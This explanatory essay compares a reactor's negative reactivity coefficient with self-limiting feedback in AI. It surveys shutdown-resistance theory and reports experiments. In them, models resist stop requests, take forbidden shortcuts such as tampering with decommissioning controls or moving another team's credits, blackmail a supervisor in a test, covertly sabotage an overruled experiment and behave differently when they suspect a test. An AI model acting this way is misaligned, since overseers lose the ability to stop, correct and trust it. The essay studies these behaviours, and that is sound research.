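# Can AI systems have self-limiting feedback, like the negative reactivity coefficient of a nuclear reactor?

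## What is a negative reactivity coefficient, and what would count as one in an AI system?

A nuclear reactor's reactivity is a measure of whether its chain reaction is growing or shrinking. A reactivity coefficient is the change in reactivity for each unit of change in some condition, such as the temperature of the fuel. In most power reactors the coefficient for fuel temperature is negative, so the chain reaction weakens as the fuel heats up. A surge in power heats the fuel, which counteracts the surge before any operator reacts and without any instrument or control rod. This is an example of self-limiting feedback, in which a growing process produces an effect that weakens it.

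The question for AI is whether anything in a system's computation, training or deployment similarly makes it tend towards stopping as it becomes more capable or more autonomous. An off switch would not count, because somebody has to decide to press it. Which mechanisms would count depends on exactly what the reactor does and does not do.

### How hotter fuel weakens a chain reaction

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these leak out of the core, other materials absorb some, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. At k = 1 the reaction holds steady, above 1 it grows, and below 1 it dies away. Small departures from 1 matter because the generations follow each other so fast. *Nuclear Physics and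 Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy training text, shows that at k = 1.002, 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after 50 generations.

Reactivity, written ρ, expresses the same thing as a distance from the steady state:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Reactivity (ρ) is zero when the reaction is steady, positive when it is growing and negative when it is shrinking. The values are small, so engineers measure them in pcm, with 1 pcm equal to 0.00001. A multiplication factor (k) of 1.002 gives a reactivity of about 200 pcm. A reactivity coefficient is the change in ρ divided by the change that caused it, so the fuel temperature coefficient is measured in pcm per kelvin.

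In ordinary reactor fuel, the coefficient is negative mainly because of uranium-238, which makes up most of the uranium and usually captures a neutron without splitting. Neutrons leave a fission at high energy and lose it in collisions, mostly with the moderator, a material such as water that slows them down. As they slow, they pass through a range of about 6 to 200 electronvolts, in which uranium-238 captures neutrons very strongly at certain narrow energies called resonances. A neutron that escapes capture in this range reaches low energy, where it readily splits uranium-235.

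Fewer neutrons get through when the fuel is hotter. A stationary uranium-238 nucleus captures only neutrons at the resonance energy. A nucleus moving towards a neutron can capture it if it is slightly slower, and one moving away can capture it if it is slightly faster. Hotter nuclei vibrate more rapidly, so they capture neutrons over a wider band of energies, an effect called Doppler broadening. The peak of the band also becomes lower, but this makes little difference because the fuel was already capturing nearly every neutron at the peak energy. The fuel now also captures neutrons with energies just outside the original band, so fewer neutrons reach low energy, fewer nuclei split, and k falls.

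Suppose a reactor is running steadily with a fuel temperature coefficient of −3 pcm per kelvin, an ordinary value for a pressurised water reactor. A control rod moves out slightly and adds 60 pcm of reactivity. This raises k from 1 to about 1.0006, so power begins to climb and the fuel warms. Each kelvin of warming removes 3 pcm, so after 20 K all of the added reactivity is gone (60 − 3 × 20 = 0), k is back at 1, and power stops rising. Leaving aside the effects of the cooling water, the reactor now runs at a somewhat higher power, enough to keep its fuel 20 K hotter than before.

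A feedback's timing matters as much as its value. Fission heats the fuel at once, but the heat takes seconds to reach the surrounding water. The DOE text therefore ranks a negative fuel coefficient above a negative moderator coefficient, because in a large surge the moderator cannot reverse the rise for several seconds. Criterion 11 in NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A*, the general design rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requires the net effect of a reactor's prompt inherent feedback to tend to compensate for a rapid rise in reactivity. Because the rule concerns the net effect, a reactor may contain feedbacks that amplify the rise, provided that the negative feedbacks outweigh them.

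### A strong case: TRIGA

TRIGA research reactors, which General Atomics developed in the 1950s, show how strong and fast the effect can be. Their fuel was designed so that, if all the available excess reactivity entered the core at once, the heated fuel would end the surge before the core was damaged (Simnad, Foushee and West, 1976, *Fuel Elements for Pulsed TRIGA® Research Reactors*).

TRIGA fuel is an alloy of uranium and zirconium hydride, so much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is inside the fuel and heats up with it. Hot hydrogen atoms vibrate and pass energy back to slow neutrons, in steps of about 0.14 electronvolts. A neutron that gains energy this way is more likely to leave the fuel element before it causes a fission, and the water outside may capture it. *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training text hosted by the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a reactivity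 coefficient of roughly −10 to −12 pcm per °C for standard fuel. Doppler broadening, a different mechanism that also makes the coefficient negative, supplies only 15–20% of that.

Operators of these reactors deliberately trigger power surges. They bring the reactor to a steady state at 10 to 300 watts, then use compressed air to fire a control rod out of the core. In a pulse recorded in January 2003, removing the rod added about 1,400 pcm of reactivity. Power peaked at 523 megawatts, about two thousand times the steady output of a typical 250-kilowatt TRIGA, and stayed above half that level for 21.7 milliseconds. The hottest fuel reached 259 °C.

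The simple Fuchs-Nordheim model accounts for the pulse's shape. About 700 of the 1,400 pcm only bring the reactor to the point where its power can grow without waiting for delayed neutrons, the small share that decaying fission products emit late. The remaining 700 pcm or so drive the pulse. At −10 pcm per °C, the average fuel temperature has to rise by about 70 °C to cancel them, and power peaks at that moment. Fission continues as power falls, so the total temperature rise is about twice that, or roughly 140 °C. Peak power grows with the square of the reactivity driving the pulse, and total energy grows in proportion to that reactivity.

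This protection has a limit, because a larger insertion makes the fuel hotter before the feedback ends the surge. A TRIGA safety document filed with the NRC uses the model to compute the largest pulse that keeps the fuel below 1,100 °C. The limit is high compared with those of other research reactors. The IAEA text reports tests on aluminium-uranium plate fuel in which an insertion of about 2.4 times the level needed to sustain growth on prompt neutrons damaged the plates, and one of 3.6 times destroyed the core violently. Standard TRIGA fuel withstood repeated pulses at 4 times that level. General Atomics' *TRIGA Advantages* attributes the difference to the delay in plate fuel's negative coefficient. General Atomics sells the TRIGA reactor, but the destructive tests are consistent with its explanation.

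### The opposite sign: Chernobyl

Whether a water-cooled uranium reactor has a negative coefficient depends on its design. In most of these reactors the water is also the moderator, and when it warms and expands, there is less of it between the fuel rods. If the core has relatively little water for its fuel, losing some means that fewer neutrons are slowed, and reactivity falls. If the core has too much water, the main effect of losing some is that the water absorbs fewer neutrons, and reactivity rises. Designers therefore use less water relative to fuel.

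The RBMK reactors at Chernobyl used graphite as the moderator and water mainly as coolant. Steam bubbles, or voids, in the water left more neutrons for fission. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that the void coefficient was −13 pcm per percent of void with fresh fuel, but +20 to +25 pcm in steady refuelling. The design documents gave it as negative in both conditions. Part of the shift occurred because the designers let staff remove the first cores' fixed neutron absorbers as the fuel burnt.

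In normal operation, other effects outweighed that of the steam, so a quick rise in power reduced reactivity overall. On 26 April 1986, the steam's effect was stronger. The reactor was at low power with too few control rods in the core, which made the void coefficient more positive. The coolant pumps were slowing down during a test, and the reduced flow produced more steam. The steam increased reactivity, which raised power and produced still more steam.

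The emergency rods made matters worse at first. They took 18 seconds to go in fully, and each rod that started fully withdrawn pushed water out of the bottom of its channel as it went in, which briefly added reactivity there. Engineers had found this fault at another plant in 1983, but according to the IAEA, there was apparently a widespread view that the conditions in which it mattered would never occur.

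### What the feedback leaves undone

Even a strong negative coefficient does not shut a reactor down. In the worked example, power settled at a higher level. After a TRIGA pulse, power falls to a comparatively low level, and an automatic system then inserts the control rods to stop what remains of the pulse.

The coefficient also doesn't remove decay heat, which fission products keep releasing after the chain reaction stops. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor had shut down, but part of the core still melted because it lost its cooling water. If a small TRIGA reactor loses its water, the surrounding air can cool it enough for it to survive, but designers of more powerful TRIGAs have to consider emergency cooling.

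A reactor that cools regains the reactivity it lost as it heated up. With a moderator coefficient of −8.2 pcm per °F, as in an example from the DOE text, a drop of 5 °F adds 41 pcm. Negative feedback holds the reactor near an operating point.

### The counterpart in AI

An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as running a program, and observes the result before choosing the next. A reward is a number that a developer's scoring procedure assigns to the agent's behaviour, with higher numbers for results the developer wants. Reinforcement learning is training that makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent.

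In an AI system, an agent's tendency to carry on corresponds to reactivity, and its capability or autonomy corresponds to temperature. The counterpart of the coefficient is the sign of the change in that tendency as capability or autonomy rises. It is negative if more capable or autonomous agents are more likely to stop, positive if they are less likely to stop, and zero if there is no difference. For example, if a weaker model stops in 60 of 100 runs in which stopping is appropriate, and a stronger model stops in 80 under the same conditions, the sign is negative. If the stronger model stops in only 40, the sign is positive. Capability has no unit like the kelvin, so we can usually hope to establish only the sign.

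In a reactor, fuel heats up during a power surge, and that heat restrains the surge. An AI agent's underlying capability, by contrast, mostly stays fixed during a run, though the agent may take more steps, gain more access or start more copies of itself. Comparing two models of different capability can therefore yield a negative coefficient without showing that any single run would slow itself down.

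The definition covers feedback on action, meaning how capability or autonomy affects an agent's tendency to stop or carry on. It doesn't cover feedback on growth, meaning how the current level of AI capability affects the speed of further gains. Feedback on growth is more closely analogous to k, and it is what people have in mind when they compare AI development with Chicago Pile-1, the first artificial reactor. It is negative when each gain makes the next one slower. The two kinds of feedback can have different signs. For example, progress could slow down while each new agent becomes harder to stop, or agents that all stop when told could speed up research.

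Both kinds of feedback differ from an outside trip, which is a separate device or rule that senses a condition and stops the system. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) makes a similar distinction for reactors. Existing plants depend on systems that start when sensors detect a change in power, pressure, temperature or flow. Newer designs rely more on passive features, such as cooling water that flows down from a tank by gravity, and inherent features, such as a core too small to build up damaging heat. Passive features are not always self-limiting. Control rods that drop under their own weight need no motor, but they are still a trip because something has to release them.

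Trips are worth having. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends for AI the layered defence used in nuclear engineering, so that safety never depends on a single barrier. It cites a 1961 accident in which a bomber broke up over North Carolina and three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its nuclear bombs failed, leaving a single switch to prevent a detonation. A spending limit or an off switch may be a sound layer of defence for an AI system, but neither is a negative coefficient.

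### Five tests for a candidate

The reactor cases suggest five conditions that a proposed AI mechanism should meet before it earns the comparison.

1. The effect arises from the process itself. Fission heats the fuel, and the hot fuel captures more neutrons. In an AI system, the growth in capability or autonomy must itself produce the tendency to stop, with no separate monitor.

2. It is fast enough. Plate fuel failed in surges that TRIGA fuel survived. An effect that appears only over months might restrain the growth of capability, but it would come too late for an agent that can do damage in minutes.

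3. It outweighs whatever speeds the process up. At Chernobyl the steam overwhelmed the other components of the power coefficient. Reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks pushes an agent to continue, and so may instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to stay in operation.

4. Neither the system nor its operator can easily remove it. Taking the uranium-238 out of a reactor means making new fuel. Chernobyl's staff, by contrast, could bypass automatic trips by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals. A developer who can train a tendency into a model can often train it out again, and has a commercial reason to do so if it interrupts useful work.

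5. It does not depend on someone judging danger correctly. Doppler broadening would have worked the same whatever engineers believed in 1983. An AI that stops when it concludes that it has become dangerous is only as reliable as that conclusion.

These conditions are demanding, and a mechanism that fails one may still be useful. For instance, a mechanism that is too slow to pass the test of speed could still limit growth gradually. If a mechanism fails the test of origin, it is a trip, and engineers should judge it by whether its sensor works, who can disable it and how long it takes to act.

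### Where the comparison breaks down

Uranium-238 in reactor fuel captures neutrons in the same way whether or not the capture ends a surge, and the core cannot learn to avoid it. A capable AI agent may be able to work out what makes it stop and find a way to its goal that avoids the trigger. It can do this without intending to evade the limit, because training that rewards completed tasks can favour any behaviour that happens to get past the obstacle. Evidence that a mechanism restrained a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that it would restrain a strong one, a problem that does not arise between two batches of the same fuel.

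The other difference is that a halted AI service may have no agreed safe state. Reactor engineers broadly agree that a reactor is safe when the chain reaction has ended, the core is cool and something continues to carry away the decay heat. But an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records can leave them in neither the old system nor the new one, and a hospital that relies on a model for triage may be worse off when the model stops. Whether the system should finish the step, undo it, hand over to a person or stop immediately depends on the task, and people with a stake in the task may disagree.

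## Why would a more capable agent keep going, and do current models do so?

Most theorists who have considered the question expect the feedback in AI agents to be positive. They argue that an agent that is better at reaching its goal has more reason to keep running and more ways to avoid being stopped. They developed this argument before any agent was capable enough to test it. Researchers have since run tens of thousands of trials on working agents, and the results are more mixed than the theory suggests.

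### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 set out the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means serve many different goals. Staying in operation is the plainest example, since a switched-off agent can do nothing more towards most goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the point with a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to stay on if it can work out that it will fail at the errand if someone switches it off.

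A weak system cannot recognize a reason to avoid shutdown, or cannot act on one. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero has no information about its off switch and cannot interfere with it, so whether it stops depends only on the people running it. If an agent understands its situation and could disable the switch or copy itself to another server, whether it stops depends partly on its goals. (Words like "wants" are shorthand for how an agent acts, both in Thornley's paper and here.) On this view, weak systems stop because they have no alternative, and greater capability removes that protection.

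### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the argument mathematically. It models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, a set of states that the agent moves between by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

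A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose an agent can turn left and be shut down, or turn right and stay forever in any one of three rooms. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so it chooses whichever of the four options has the highest reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these options in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so turning right is optimal in the other 18. With 99 rooms instead of three, shutdown would be optimal in only 1% of the assignments.

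Turner and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. For any reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling its values among states make it optimal to end up elsewhere as make it optimal to end up in a given terminal state. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, which ends when a ghost catches the player. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions make it optimal not to die at once, even though most of them differ greatly from the game's real scoring.

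They also define power as the reward an agent can expect to obtain from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in permanently has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. An agent with more options has more power, and shutdown leaves it with only one option.

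The theorems apply to optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can fully observe, but real policies are rarely optimal and real tasks rarely meet that condition. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, which puts almost all the weight on the distant future. "Most" here means most ways of reshuffling rewards among states, all counted equally, although developers choose reward functions deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but think it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

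Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result from optimal policies to any retargetable decision-making procedure. A procedure is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward function, redirects it to a different outcome. An agent with power can bring about far more outcomes than one without it, so most settings would direct a capable agent towards an outcome that requires power.

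These theorems compare reward functions rather than weak and strong agents, so they don't establish the sign of the feedback on their own. The sign is positive if training brings more capable agents closer to optimal behaviour and if those agents can reach more states besides shutdown (more rooms on the right of the fork). Both conditions seem likely, but neither is part of the proof.

### Thornley's first theorem

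Thornley starts with an agent that has finished training and may have any preferences. People can press a button that shuts it down. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability g. The agent can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h.

The first theorem is that an agent that prefers the outcomes of staying on will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers the outcomes of shutdown will try to cause the press. The proof needs six conditions, most of which amount to basic consistency. The agent's preferences are transitive, and its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It thinks at least one step ahead. It would rather have a higher chance of something it prefers, and it doesn't mind shifts in probability between things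 it ranks equally. Finally, it has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. Under these conditions, trying to prevent the press is a way to make a preferred outcome more likely.

The theorem does not require an agent to put numbers on outcomes, but numbers make the role of capability easier to see. Let U be the value the agent attaches to staying on, P the value it attaches to shutdown, and c the cost of interfering. Preventing the press is then better than leaving the button alone when

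(g − f) × (U − P) > c

Suppose U is 10, P is 4 and c is 1. A weak agent might cut the chance of a press only from 50% to 40%. It would gain 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6, which is less than c, so it leaves the button alone. A stronger agent that can cut the chance to 5% gains 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, so it interferes. Greater ability probably also raises U, because the agent achieves more while it runs, and lowers c. Each of these changes makes the agent harder to stop, so the feedback is positive whenever U is greater than P. If P is greater than U, ability helps the agent bring about its own shutdown, which is the idea behind proposals for shutdown-seeking AI.

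An agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would not try to influence the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference. For example, an agent that prefers finding more facts might find between 0 and 5 in a short run, and between 0 and 5 in a long one. That makes 36 pairings of a short run with a long run, and if the agent's preferences are transitive and complete, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. Training for neutrality about shutdown is meant to make the agent's preferences incomplete, so that this limit no longer applies. According to a third theorem, the more patient an agent is, meaning the more weight it gives to the future, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. Patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

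Developers could try to train agents to be averse to tampering with the button, so that the remaining condition is no longer met. Thornley doubts that anyone using present methods could be confident that this aversion was general and strong enough to hold in all likely circumstances.

### Thorstad's reply

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes how much follows from these arguments. An agent may have many goals, and some, such as respecting what people want, can conflict with staying in operation. So even if self-preservation would help with one goal, it may not help with all of them taken together. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner says so. On this reading, Thornley's theorem describes what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop.

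The inequality above can represent this. Suppose the agent loses 8 units of value if it carries on after a request to stop. Staying on is then worth 10 − 8 = 2, less than the 4 it assigns to shutdown, so it has no reason to prevent the press, however skilled it is. But this depends on the size of the penalty. If a later model can achieve 15 by carrying on and has the same penalty of 8, staying on is worth 7, and the model again has a reason to resist. For a model to stay obedient as it becomes more capable, training has to give obedience either absolute priority or a weight that grows with what the model could gain by continuing.

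Thorstad also objects that the instrumental convergence thesis does little to support claims about catastrophes. Arguments for extinction risk assume that agents will resist shutdown when their actions are about to cause a disaster, but a disaster would frustrate many of the goals an agent might have. This is a fair criticism of those arguments, but it matters less here because an agent that ignores a stop request while editing someone's code already lacks a negative coefficient. Thorstad does not expect critics to deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene.

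The sharpest disagreement is over how agents will behave in situations they never met in training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that many reward functions fit an agent's training equally well but differ about such situations. In some of them, any reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping two of its values. If training is equally likely to produce any of these functions, and the agent has many ways to carry on, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks it implausible that they are equally likely, because models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never saw one in training.

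Thorstad makes a strong case against the claim that capable agents must resist being stopped, but this does not provide a negative coefficient. If an agent stops because training taught it to respect requests, further training can weaken that tendency, and nothing in the argument implies that the tendency strengthens as the agent becomes more capable. Experiments are needed to find out whether training has made current models willing to stop.

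### The maths-problem experiment

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, they received a notice that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

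The most capable models resisted shutdown most, which looks like a positive coefficient. But GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 resisted at similar rates in the original test and differed widely once the wording changed, and capability can't explain that difference. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Explaining that the models should allow shutdown even if it interrupted their task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown came before "literally any other instruction".

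In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind removed the effect altogether. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models exactly how to allow a shutdown, which was to keep fetching the next problem. All three complied, including when they were told that a more capable system would replace them. Models with a strong drive to survive should have resisted in that case. The effect more likely arose because the models were told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from doing so, and many put the problems first.

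That explanation does not refute instrumental convergence, because Russell's robot also has no wish to survive and its only goal is to fetch coffee. The reanalysis shows that the tendency to finish a task was weak enough in these models for one clear sentence to override it.

Thorstad adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the resistance came from one model. The last point understates the resistance of the other twelve, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs until the researchers told them not to.

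### Stop requests in the middle of a job

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to stop and observed what the model did next. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (difficult command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real sessions between developers and coding agents). They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each source, with six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

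An agent has good reason to distrust a message that tells it to stop mid-task, because attackers plant such messages. The researchers therefore gave the models a way to check whether a trusted operator had signed the request. With the check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. If training left models equally likely to favour any behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, these rates would be far higher, so the results support Thorstad against Krakovna and Kramar.

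Some models resisted even after the check confirmed that the request was genuine, which accounted for 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat. In one case Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, verified the request and then put off stopping because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. On Terminal-Bench, models most often said that the request looked suspicious (38.6% of failures), although few of them used the check. In another 22.0% of failures, they put the task first.

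Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without any means of verification. Resistance rose for every model on at least one of the two benchmarks. In 77% of these failures, the model kept working without explicitly refusing to stop. In a further test, they hid forged stop requests in files and query results that the agents would read, so the right response was to keep working.

| Model (developer) | Resistance on Terminal-Bench 2 with signature check | Resistance without check | Forged requests obeyed, out of 32 |
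|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When the models could not verify stop requests, those that stopped most reliably for genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with forged ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted only 4.0% of the genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 forgeries. Fable 5 obeyed one forgery, but it also ignored 23.0% of genuine requests when it could not verify them, and none when it could. This makes it harder to infer a coefficient from stopping rates, because a model that gets better at spotting forgeries will seem more resistant in a test without verification, although its willingness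 to obey its real operator may not have changed.

One of the six wordings told the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget (tokens are the units of text a model processes) and had to stop immediately. Without the signature check, models resisted this request more than any other, at rates of 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. Some models treated it as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A signal meant to end the work made the agent work faster, which is the reverse of damping. But reading the request as a deadline accounted for only 4.2% of the stated reasons for failures in the main tests on SWE-bench, and under 1% elsewhere.

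On SWE-bench, agents became harder to stop as a run went on. Their resistance to requests to stop rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, partly because more models replied that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, resistance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end. On SWE-chat, it hardly changed. None of these patterns resembles a reactor's response to its own heat. An agent near the end of a job is sometimes more eager to finish because it has less left to do.

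The tests were narrow. The researchers blocked any commands that a model issued after the request, and no model could stop a request from being sent. An agent that persuaded its operator never to press the button would have had a perfect score. The tests also covered only resistance that serves an assigned task, not resistance that stems from goals a model acquired in training.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a simulated case that comes closer to this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional company founder and found signs that the founder was cheating investors. The founder told the model to stop taking actions, but it later wrote to the investors, warning them not to rely on figures it had sent them earlier. Many people would sympathise with the warning, but the model understood an instruction to stop and disobeyed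 it on principle. A less capable model might have missed the fraud.

### Forbidden shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied a wider range of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, including taking resources and disabling shutdown controls. They built seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent must finish some analyses before the machine it runs on is decommissioned, and the shortcut is to tamper with the controls to keep the machine running. In another, it must keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval.

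Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models took it in 57 of those, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The policy allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions, and the reported differences between versions imply that these two account for 18 of the 86 cases.

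Models took the forbidden shortcut more often when they needed it to complete the task. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would work, models took it in 37 of 210 runs, compared with 4 of 210 in the ordinary version, a rise of 15.7 percentage points. Telling models that the task was critical made no difference, and adding existential stakes lowered the rate by half a point. When the policy allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task reduced its use by 7.6 points.

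Usefulness matters, as the theory predicts, but the typical case was modest. In 74 of the 83 cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed from the records, the agent first tried the official route. In the blocked version of the budget task, one model, GLM-5.1, moved 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would reconcile them later. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Small changes to the environment also had a large effect. In a follow-up with the Gemini models on the three worst tasks, shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy. Giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck produced the same reduction.

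A model with a negative coefficient would leave a task unfinished when the only way forward is forbidden. Some models do this reliably. There is little sign that capability is the reason, because the two Gemini models had almost the same rate (17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), although Flash belongs to Google's lighter, faster line.

### Does resistance rise from one generation to the next?

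Taken at face value, the experiments disagree about whether resistance rises or falls with capability. In the maths-problem study, the most capable models resisted most. In ShutdownMod, with the signature check, Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open model, had the highest rate on Terminal-Bench, and Fable 5 had the lowest. Without the check, Fable 5 had the third-highest rate. None of these comparisons isolates capability, because the models come from different companies with different training.

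Successive models from a single developer make a better comparison, though still a rough one. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 4, in a fictional test, had blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down. The company has since reported substantial progress on that test with later, more capable models. Anthropic knew about the failure and trained against it, so the improvement is not a negative coefficient. A developer that stopped this training would have no reason to expect the improvement to continue.

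Lynch and colleagues also tested successive models, using a scenario in which managers have overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment that is about to start. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered openly but without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The rate rose, fell and rose again, while capability rose throughout. The researchers warn against ranking models on twenty runs each, especially because they developed the scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5. Even so, the rate varied more than one would expect if capability were the main influence. Changes in training between versions are a more natural explanation.

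None of these studies ran the cleaner experiment of training models of several sizes by the same method and interrupting them in the same tasks.

Evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, would still be a problem. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will underestimate how often it resists. If more capable models are also better at recognising tests, measured resistance could fall from one generation to the next, making the feedback look negative, even though actual resistance stayed the same or rose.

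The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common safeguard in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Researchers also search that text for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

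Suspicion of a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In the scenario about the overruled research agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model. It also secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, while only one other model acted covertly, in a single run. Gemini sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it did not, so the link within its own runs was weak. In *Instrumental Choices*, reviewers found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and in 10 of those the model did not take the shortcut. One Gemini model reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Nobody knows how many other models suspected a test but left this out of their written reasoning.

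Tests built from real work reduce the problem of models recognizing an evaluation. Biyani and colleagues asked two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Benchmark transcripts that included the stop request scored around 0.95 or higher. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.788, close to the 0.807 that the same judges gave to transcripts of genuine use. In the SWE-chat tests, four of the seven models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5) showed no resistance in 3,000 tests each, while Qwen resisted in 6.1%. The judges are older than the models under test, and a newer model may detect clues that they missed.

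## Does growth in AI capability slow itself down?

Negative feedback is more plausible for growth in AI capability than for an agent's response to a stop request, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and each further improvement then takes more work. But a more capable AI can also do more of that work, so growth slows itself only if the difficulty of research rises faster than AI's ability to do it. Estimates from 2025 differ on whether it does, and measurements from the autumn of 2026 show progress speeding up.

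### Chicago Pile-1

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose the development of superhuman AI, compare it with the first artificial nuclear reactor. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes how Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and 330 tonnes of graphite under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. On 2 December 1942, Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the reaction would now climb without levelling off. The multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and radioactivity doubled about every two minutes. After 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, it had risen about 16,000-fold, and Fermi shut the pile down.

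The pile grew this slowly because of delayed neutrons, which make up about 0.6% of the total, as Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the pile could grow only as fast as they arrived. If k had been only about 0.65% higher, so that prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and nobody could have put the rod back in time.

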